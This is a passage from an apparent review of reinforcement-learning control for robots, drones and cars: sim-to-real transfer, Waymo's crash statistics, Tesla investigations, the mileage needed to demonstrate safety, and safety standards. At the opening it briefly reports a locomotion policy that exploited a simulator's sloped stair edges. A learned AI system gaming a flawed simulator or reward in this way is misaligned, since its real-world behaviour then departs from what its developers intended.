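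The simulator's terrain format could not represent perfectly vertical stair edges, and the policy learned to exploit the slight slope, which real stairs don't have. Miki and colleagues had to rebuild the simulated stairs from boxes. This kind of error is hard to remove by randomising the simulation, because every simulated staircase had it.

Falling back on body sensing works on stairs because the robot can touch a step and recover, but it cannot touch the far side of a gap. Miki and colleagues warn that their robot may step off a ledge because its policy treats unseen ground as continuous. *CAP* (2026) tests this fallback on a simulated two-legged robot with badly corrupted depth images. A policy that switched to body sensing when the images became unreliable still climbed stairs in 81% of trials, but it failed every trial with a gap, a platform or a hurdle. CAP's own policy learned to reconstruct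 clean depth from the corrupted images and succeeded in 98% of trials overall. The comparison somewhat favors CAP's policy, because the switching policy had trained with only ordinary sensor noise.

ANYmal's controller relies on conventional software to build its terrain map, so it is not strictly end-to-end. The more recent *STEP* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It trained one network to turn small depth images and body readings into targets for the 23 joints of a two-legged robot. PPO trained the encoder and the policy together in simulation. The encoder was also trained to predict each sensor's features from the other's, and its own next state from the current state and action. The physical robot succeeded in 98 of 100 trials on stairs, stepping stones, a 40-centimetre platform and a 70-centimetre gap. In some of the stair trials, it moved backwards with no view of the steps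 behind it. At 95% confidence, the failure rate on these courses is at most about 6%.

Robots still struggle in unfamiliar surroundings. *REDACT* (2026) reports that an earlier policy for a four-legged robot cleared plain hurdles in all five trials but failed all five trials in a setting with distracting objects. The paper's new policy, designed to handle visual disturbances absent from its training, crossed logs in seven of ten trials at each of two forest sites. *PROOF* (2026) explicitly estimates how unfamiliar the depth image is and blocks the image when the estimate is high.

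### Racing drones

In June 2022, a drone called Swift beat human champions at racing (Kaufmann et al., *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). Swift learned its control policy through RL, but a separate perception stage processed the camera images first, so the system was not fully end-to-end. Systems with separate stages are still very strong. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone with separate modules for vision, position estimation and control that was competitive with a champion pilot in an arena without external tracking equipment.

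Racing directly from images is harder. *Dream to Fly* (2025) used model-based RL to train a policy on camera pixels alone. The policy learned by itself to turn the camera towards the gates, and it flew a physical drone at up to 9 metres per second. The images it received in flight were computer renderings, so the trial tested the policy with real motors and aerodynamics but not with real camera images.

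*SkyDreamer* (2025) closes much of that gap. A separate step marks the gate pixels in images from the drone's own camera, and a policy trained by model-based RL turns these rough masks directly into motor commands. The physical drone flew an inverted loop without external help. The masks help with transfer because they make simulated and real images look alike, but a policy that receives only gate pixels cannot avoid a person standing beside a gate.

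### Learning household and factory tasks from practice

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, reports the largest of these experiments, in which a vision-language-action model controls robot arms that fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. The model receives images from three cameras and the positions of the arms and grippers, but the system has no touch sensors. The reward is −1 for every step until the task is done, with a large penalty for failure.

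Training on the real robots repeats three steps:

1. The robots attempt the task. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
2. A value network learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, with an extra input that labels each action "positive" or "negative" according to its advantage.

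When the robot works on its own, the label is always "positive", so the policy produces the kind of actions that went well.

For example, the value network might predict that a shirt will take another 300 steps and, 50 steps later, that it will take another 220. The advantage is then −50 − 220 + 300 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot had dropped a sleeve and the second prediction had been 290 steps, the advantage would have been −40. The labels replace PPO's probability ratio, which is hard to compute for a model that generates movements this way.

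Amin and colleagues mainly report *throughput*, the number of successes per hour. A robot that takes three minutes per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time has a throughput of 16. Cutting the time to two minutes and raising the success rate to 90% increases throughput to 27, so speed can matter more than reliability. Practice more than doubled throughput for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. The robots also made espresso for 13 hours straight, though not necessarily without mistakes.

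Part of the improvement comes from human corrections. For box assembly, each of two training rounds included 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections, so the result mixes reward and imitation. Throughput fell after the first round before doubling after the second. The T-shirt experiment is a cleaner test of the reward because nobody intervened. Two rounds of 300 attempts raised throughput by 50%. In a stricter version, the robot had to fold one particular shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often caused mistakes. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. RL can therefore remove a specific fault, but this test provides little evidence about other clothes.

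Amin and colleagues also found that PPO barely improved the policy. This is weak evidence against PPO, because they ran it on data that earlier policies had collected, and PPO is designed for data from the current policy.

The robots still need people to label outcomes, correct mistakes and reset the scene. Automatic scoring would save much of this work, but it has risks, as the wrongly opened drawers in the later trial by Luo and colleagues showed.

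### How the error in simulated sound varies with frequency

Navigation by sound has been harder to transfer from simulation to physical robots. SoundSpaces and similar programs model sound much as one would model light, by tracing rays that bounce off surfaces. This works well for short waves, such as a 5,000-hertz wave, which is about 7 centimetres long. But a 100-hertz wave is 3.4 metres long and bends around furniture and corners in ways that rays do not.

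In *Sim2Real Transfer for Audio-Visual Navigation with Frequency-Adaptive Acoustic Field Prediction*, Chen, Ramos and colleagues (2024) measured how well navigation by sight and sound transfers from simulation to a physical robot. Their network takes a depth image and one second of sound, and predicts the *acoustic field*, a map of how loud the sound is at each point within a few metres of the robot. The robot then drives to the loudest point, which tends to lie towards the door if the sound comes from another room. The network learned from simulated examples and a conventional planner steers the robot, so no part of the system learned from a reward.

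Chen and colleagues divided the frequency range into five equal bands and trained a separate network on each band in simulation. They tested the networks on real recordings of white noise, which has equal energy at all frequencies. Low frequencies tended to give larger errors, but the error did not fall steadily as frequency rose. A network that used all the frequencies misplaced the loudest point by 0.86 metres on average, a larger error than that of the network trained on the best single band. The additional frequencies made the prediction worse because the simulator had rendered some of them badly.

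The best band is of no use if a sound has hardly any energy in it. Chen and colleagues therefore give each band a weight and use the band with the highest one:

w = (1/e)⁵ × (r/r_max)^0.8

Here e is the band's measured error in metres, r is its energy in the current sound, and r_max is the energy of the strongest band. Suppose the strongest band has an error of 0.8 metres and another has an error of 0.6 metres but only a fifth of the energy. Their weights are 3.1 and 3.5, so the robot uses the weaker but more accurate band. If that band had only a tenth of the energy, its weight would be 2.0 and the robot would use the strongest band.

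On real recordings of sounds that were not in the training data, this method reduced the average direction error from 13 degrees to 2 and the distance error from 0.74 to 0.63 metres. But using the band with the most energy also gave a direction error of 2 degrees, with a distance error of 0.70 metres. Most of the improvement in direction therefore came from ignoring weak bands rather than from identifying where the simulator is inaccurate.

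Chen and colleagues' complete system found the source of the sound in 15 of 20 runs on a real robot. They also tested a policy trained end to end by RL, which failed every run on the robot even though it had succeeded in 82% of simulated episodes, compared with 91% for their own system.

This is the most direct evidence that reward-trained navigation by sound can fail to transfer, but it doesn't show that hearing caused the failure. Chen and colleagues suspect the physical differences between simulation and reality, many of which their own system avoided by leaving the driving to the robot's existing navigation software. Transfer is also possible, since Gao, Li and colleagues (2023) had already reported in *Sonicverse* that an agent trained in their simulator could navigate by sight and sound in real rooms.

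### BCNav: replacing sound with an angle

*BCNav* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that robots should not learn hearing and vision jointly, because simulating sound takes a lot of computation and the results are unreliable. In its system, a conventional program estimates the direction of the sound, and the learned policy receives only that angle and depth images.

The program estimates a sound's direction using eight microphones in a ring about 7 centimetres wide. Sound takes at most 0.2 milliseconds to cross the ring, and the order in which it reaches the microphones depends on its direction. For each possible direction, the program calculates the delays that a sound from there would cause, shifts the recordings to cancel those delays, and checks how well they line up. It chooses the direction with the best match and requires no training.

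The policy learned without rewards, by imitating a shortest-path planner in 800 simulated buildings. DAgger added corrections for the policy's own mistakes. To prepare the policy for real microphones, Kang and colleagues used domain randomisation, adding random errors to the angle. The errors were usually around 10 degrees, but 15% of the readings were completely random.

In unfamiliar simulated buildings, the policy succeeded in 96.5% of episodes when the typical error in the sound's direction was at most 15 degrees. With directions estimated from simulated sound, the success rate was 71.1%. Depth is also essential. A simple controller that always turned towards the sound succeeded in only 11.8% of episodes, even with perfect directions.

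Kang and colleagues then put the policy on a four-wheeled robot without fine-tuning and ran ten trials in each of five settings. The last column gives the 95% limit on the failure rate:

| Setting | Successes in ten trials | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| Room with little echo | 10 | 26% |
| Same room, with obstacles | 7 | 61% |
| Same room, moving sound | 10 | 26% |
| Straight corridor | 10 | 26% |
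| T-junction in a corridor | 2 | 96% |

In the trials with obstacles, most failures were collisions with objects outside the camera's 60-degree view, which the robot hit while turning sharply. At the T-junction, the sound source was around a corner, so little sound reached the robot directly, while strong reflections arrived from the corridor walls. A reflection reaches the microphones with the same delays as sound from a source behind the wall, so the program gave the direction of the reflected sound rather than that of the source. The strongest reflection changed as the robot moved, which made the angle jump and the robot swing back and forth beside the wall.

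Around a corner, the readings can stay wrong for many steps in a row. The random errors in training had not prepared the policy for this, because each one was independent of the last. The policy uses the four most recent readings, and the chance that all four were completely random in training was 0.15⁴, or about 0.05%. A single bad reading therefore does little harm. Kang and colleagues identify persistent errors as the main cause of failure in simulation as well. The policy might cope better if it had a longer memory or were trained with persistent errors.

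The trials show that the simple design can work on a real robot when the sound has a clear path. They don't show that it works better than end-to-end learning, because Kang and colleagues didn't test an end-to-end policy on the same robot. The end-to-end policy that failed in the 2024 trials ran on a different robot, in different rooms and with different microphones.

The simulated results also leave unclear whether separating hearing from vision is an advantage. Kang and colleagues call their test stricter than the one in which Chen and colleagues' system scored 91%, partly because they say that system had trained in the test buildings, but Chen and colleagues describe those buildings as unseen. Chen and colleagues also tested a conventional direction estimator with a planner, a design much like BCNav's. It succeeded in only 2% of episodes, which they attribute to echoes and noise. BCNav's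 eight microphones and learned policy may explain why it did so much better, but only a test of designs with and without the separation on the same robot, including around corners, would show whether it helps.

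## Evidence from cars on public roads

Researchers have trained a driving policy by trial and error in a real car, but the road was private. Published reports of tests of reward-trained policies on public roads give few details, and the companies with the longest records of driving there disclose little about how they use rewards.

### Research trials on real cars

In 2018, a team at the London company Wayve taught a Renault Twizy, a small two-seat electric car, to stay in its lane. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) describe the experiment in *Learning to Drive in a Day* (KE:SAI's 2026 article has the same title). The policy received the car's speed, its steering angle and images from one front camera, and chose a new steering angle and a target speed. The reward was forward speed. An episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h, so the policy learned to drive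 as far as possible without a takeover. It had no map, lane labels or recordings of human driving.

The team used deep deterministic policy gradient, an actor-critic method whose actor learns to output the single command that the critic rates highest. They added random noise to the commands so that the car would try alternatives. After each episode, the safety driver returned the car to the middle of the lane while the onboard computer spent about 25 seconds updating the network.

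In one version, the reward trained every layer, starting from random weights. In another, a separate network learned to compress the camera images by reconstructing them, and the policy learned from the compressed version. The team tested both on the same 250 metres of road:

| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always straight ahead | none | none | none | 11 |
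| Reward trains every layer | 35 | 299 m | 37 min | 1 |
| Compressed images | 11 | 196 m | 15 min | 0 |

The better policy finished the route after training on less than the route's full length, which is fast. But the table gives the best result for each version, and one 250-metre drive without a takeover is weak evidence of reliability. If takeovers happen at random, a policy that needs one every 83 metres on average would complete such a drive 5% of the time. The policy also never had to handle traffic, because the team discarded training episodes that other drivers interrupted.

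Kendall and colleagues recognised that their reward would become less useful as the car improved. A policy that needs help once in 1,000 kilometres receives almost no information from a day's driving. Later teams moved the trial and error into simulators and used real cars mainly for testing:

| System | Sensors | Where the reward training took place | Road test | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
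| Kendall and colleagues | one camera, speed, steering angle | on the car | 250 m of private road | 0 or 1 |
| RAD-2 | several cameras | simulation, after imitation | urban traffic, no distance or route given | no figures given |
| Alpamayo-R1 | two front cameras, the car's motion | recorded scenes, after imitation | urban streets, no distance or route given | none |

For RAD-2, Gao and colleagues report better "perceived safety" and smoother driving on a real vehicle. Perceived safety is an impression, and a car can drive smoothly while following the car ahead too closely. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a test car that handled complex urban situations without human intervention, including a turn at a traffic light. The paper concludes that the improvements in simulation carried over to the road. Showing this would require driving comparable routes with the earlier model, and the paper reports no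 such comparison.

Yang and colleagues also list real-vehicle tests of two other post-trained planners, HDP and DriveAnchor. They say that most academic groups lack the vehicles, safety drivers and permits for such tests. That explains why the tests are rare, but a team that has already tested its policy on the road could easily publish the distance driven and the number of takeovers.

### What companies disclose about their systems

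Companies describe their deployed systems in release notes, blog posts and talks. Most of the descriptions below date from 2024 and 2025, and later software may differ.

Tesla's cars rely on cameras and have no LiDAR. The release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, from early 2024, describe a single end-to-end network that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, listed the network's inputs as video, the car's motion, the route and sound, so the system is multimodal even without LiDAR. He also presented a learned simulator that Tesla can use for testing and reinforcement learning. Tesla has not published its reward function or said how much reinforcement learning changed the policy that customers use.

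Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four LiDARs, six radars and external microphones. In December 2025 the company described a design between the modular and end-to-end extremes. The main parts exchange learned features and can train together, but they also produce explicit information about objects and roads, and a separate component checks the planned path. Waymo says it uses reinforcement learning in simulation. In 2022, its researchers reported that adding reinforcement learning to imitation learning reduced failures in the hardest simulated scenarios by 38%. That policy received a map and the positions of road users instead of raw sensor data, and the paper doesn't show what software the taxis run.

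Wayve supplies carmakers with an end-to-end driving system. A Nissan prototype that used it in 2025 had 11 cameras, five radars and one LiDAR. Wayve's early experiment with the Twizy used reward training, but the company has not disclosed what part such training plays in its commercial system.

The Chinese companies advertise reinforcement learning more openly:

- **Momenta** supplies several carmakers, so the sensors vary by car. In April 2025 it announced R6, a driving model that it described as based on reinforcement learning.
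- **XPeng** removed LiDAR from its newer models and kept cameras and radar. In 2025 it described training a model with 72 billion parameters, partly by reinforcement learning, and distilling it into smaller models for cars. The second version of its vision-language-action model goes from images to actions without producing text in between.
- **Li Auto** combines cameras with LiDAR. In March 2025 it presented MindVLA, a vision-language-action model for which it described reinforcement learning in rebuilt street scenes and training on human preferences.

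These statements make it likely that reward training contributes to how some cars on the road drive. They don't specify which layers it changes, what the reward penalises or how much it improves the driving. No company in this group has published a road comparison of its system with and without that training.

### Waymo's crash record

The most detailed public record belongs to Waymo. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

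| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The local comparison matters because a national average would be a poor guide to either San Francisco, where the human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles, or Los Angeles, where it is 2.49. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its analysis does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are usually higher late at night. None of the areas has much snow.

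Many human drivers don't report crashes, while Waymo has to report even minor ones. The human benchmark for injury crashes therefore includes a correction for the 32% assumed to go unreported. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

The figure for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply three, where human drivers would have had about 58. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo counts a crash in this category only if the police report confirms a serious injury or a death, and it lists cases without an available report as unknown. A few more confirmed cases would change the percentage, but the reduction would still be large.

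In Atlanta, the same record gives little information about serious injuries. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 on average over the same distance. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none.

Waymo's researchers published the method in peer-reviewed papers, the latest covering 56.7 million miles, and the company provides the data for others to check. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo (2026) quotes in an earlier update, thinks the consistency across cities supports the result.

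An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, supports the general finding. It examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million miles, driverless Waymo cars had 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. That rate is 68% below the rate for human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as Waymo's own figure.

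The researchers had to judge from each report whether an ordinary driver would have called the police, and they decided that this was true of only 22% of all the companies' automated crashes. If they had missed half of Waymo's qualifying crashes, its rate would still be about 36% below the human rate. The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

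IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other driverless fleets because those companies did not disclose their mileage. Ten crashes might be an excellent record over 50 million miles or a terrible one over 500,000.

### Investigations and recalls

Crash rates leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because they could drive past stopped school buses.

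A month later, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to a reposted Verge article on Waymo's first 170 million miles (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph and the child reported minor injuries. Waymo says the car had slowed to about 6 mph when it hit the child. The US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. The crash counts towards Waymo's injury rate but not its serious-injury rate, and neither rate measures whether the car should have been going more slowly.

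The largest investigations concern Tesla's supervised system, which requires the driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation covering 2.88 million cars. It was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's report *US to investigate nearly 2.9 million “Full Self-Driving” Teslas*. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. A year earlier, NHTSA had opened an investigation of about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility.

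These numbers can justify an investigation, but they aren't enough to calculate a crash rate. The 2.88 million cars include all those equipped with the software, whether or not their owners use it, and the reports cover only incidents that somebody brought to the regulator's attention.

It can also be unclear whether the system was driving. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Texas at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe after a Tesla slams into a Texas home* (2026) says the car was using an automated driving feature. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) attributes that claim to the driver's statement to sheriff's deputies. The car's data could show whether the system was on, whether the driver had pressed a pedal, and what the network commanded.

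Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that the regulator was reviewing a petition, concerning roughly 1,000 vehicles, about speeding by Tesla's own taxi service. In October 2026 the allegation was under review, which is an earlier step than an investigation or a recall.

A recall shows that a company had to correct a defect. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because its supervised driving system could, for example, roll through stop signs. As with Waymo's school-bus recall, the fix was a software update that didn't require a visit to a garage.

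### Supervised cars, driverless cars and human drivers

A supervised system's crash record measures the software and the driver together. If the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the driver corrects 99 out of 100, the car crashes once every million miles. Without the driver, it would crash 100 times as often.

Now suppose an update halves the number of mistakes, but the driver starts to trust the system and corrects only 97 out of 100. The car then crashes about once every 670,000 miles, so its record gets worse even though the software has improved. IIHS warns that watching an automated system is monotonous and tires drivers, and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

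Crash rates can also mislead when a system and human drivers use different mixes of roads. If human drivers crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million in cities, and drive the same distance on each, they average 2.5 crashes per million miles. A system that matches them on each kind of road but does 90% of its driving on motorways would average 1.3. Its crash rate would be 48% lower even though it is no safer on either kind of road.

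Waymo avoids much of this problem with its local comparison, but its cars still differ from the average human-driven car. They are recent and well maintained, and Quartz (2026) cites analysts who point out that they drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The human benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers, which is right for judging whether replacing today's average driving would reduce crashes, but it doesn't show whether Waymo's cars drive better than an attentive, sober person in a new car.

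The records of Waymo and Tesla can't show whether a car needs LiDAR, because the companies differ in supervision, roads, maps and software as well as in sensors.

### Why a fleet's record says little about reinforcement learning

A low crash rate could come from the sensors, the maps, imitation learning, the component that checks planned paths, or the decision to stay off certain roads, and a serious crash may have nothing to do with the policy. Understanding AI, a newsletter that reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes, describes one in Austin in which the front left wheel came off.

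Measuring the effect of the reward training would require two otherwise identical fleets, one with that training and one without. The necessary distance can be estimated from

miles per fleet ≈ 7.84 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

where a and b are the two crash rates, and 7.84 is the value for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence. Suppose the training lowers the rate of injury crashes from 0.80 to 0.67 per million miles, a worthwhile improvement of 16%. Each fleet would then need about 680 million miles, two and a half times Waymo's total. Simulation is a much cheaper place to make this comparison, with the usual doubts about whether the result carries over to the road.

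Failures are also hard to trace to a cause. A Tesla that runs a red light may have learned to do so from a reward that omitted traffic lights or from human drivers who ran them, or its network may have failed to recognise the light. An investigator would need the training records and a test of earlier versions of the network to distinguish these causes.

### How many miles would demonstrate safety

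In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to demonstrate their safety by driving alone. They started from the US rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in m miles is e^(−λm). To rule out a rate of λ or higher with 95% confidence, this probability must fall to 5%:

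e^(−λm) = 0.05

m = −ln(0.05) / λ = 3.00 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which at the human death rate would mean driving 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the first target even if there had been no deaths. Waymo also reports deaths and serious injuries as a single category, so its published data don't give a death rate. The national death rate of 1.09 includes rural roads and motorways, so it is a poor benchmark for city taxis.

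The calculation assumes that the same system drives all the miles. Waymo covers more than 4 million miles a week, so one unchanged version would need about 16 months to reach 275 million. If the company replaced its software every six weeks, each version would drive about 24 million miles. A version with no deaths over that distance could still have a true fatality rate of up to 12.5 per 100 million miles, 11 times the human figure.

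Miles driven by an earlier version still have some relevance to a new version if the two are similar, but developers need evidence that they are. Retraining a large network can change its behaviour in situations that the developers did not intend to affect, as CLEAR's low score on traffic signs suggests.

Injury crashes are more frequent than deaths, so they give a faster check. Over 24 million miles, human drivers would have about 90 injury crashes according to Waymo's benchmark, while Waymo's cars would have 16 at their average rate. Crash counts would reveal within weeks if a new version lost most of this advantage. But fewer minor injuries don't guarantee fewer deaths, since fatal crashes may happen in different, rarer situations. Road miles alone therefore can't justify releasing each new version.

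### What rules and standards require

Current rules and standards rely on evidence besides miles driven, because nobody can drive enough miles before each release. They apply to both learned and hand-written systems, and none of the four sources below requires a mathematical proof that a neural network is correct.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes rules that many countries use to approve vehicles before sale. Its Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane without supervision. Under the guidance for this regulation, the automated system should avoid a collision with a car cutting in if a modelled competent human driver could have avoided it. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the other car and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, during which a vehicle at 60 km/h travels 19 metres.

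UNECE's draft global rules for automated driving, prepared for a vote in June 2026, are broader. A manufacturer has to show that it manages safety throughout development and use, present a structured safety argument, pass tests on tracks and roads, and report on how its cars perform after sale. A separate UNECE regulation covers software updates, and another requires supervised systems to check that the driver is paying attention.

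The United States requires no such approval before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate and demand a recall afterwards. Technical standards therefore matter mostly because companies choose to follow them or because courts and insurers may ask whether they did.

*ISO 21448* covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken. For example, a car can hit a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van even when its camera, network and brakes all work as designed. The manufacturer has to identify such situations, reduce the risk from the known ones, and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable.

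*UL 4600*, a US standard, requires a *safety case*, an argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. It does not prescribe a design or a maximum crash rate. The maker must also choose indicators that would reveal false assumptions once the cars are in use. If the argument assumes that the car stops for school buses, each failure to stop is evidence against the argument, even without a crash. Waymo treats its crash statistics as a check on its safety case and says that they do not by themselves establish that a system is safe enough to release.

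*ISO/PAS 8800*, published in December 2024, specifically covers machine learning in road vehicles. Under it, makers should derive safety requirements for the learned component, show that the training and test data cover the intended conditions, and keep monitoring the component after release. For a policy trained with rewards, this coverage has to include the situations the simulator generated and the behaviour the reward favoured. A large collection of human driving data would not reveal, for example, that the reward had no penalty for running a red light.
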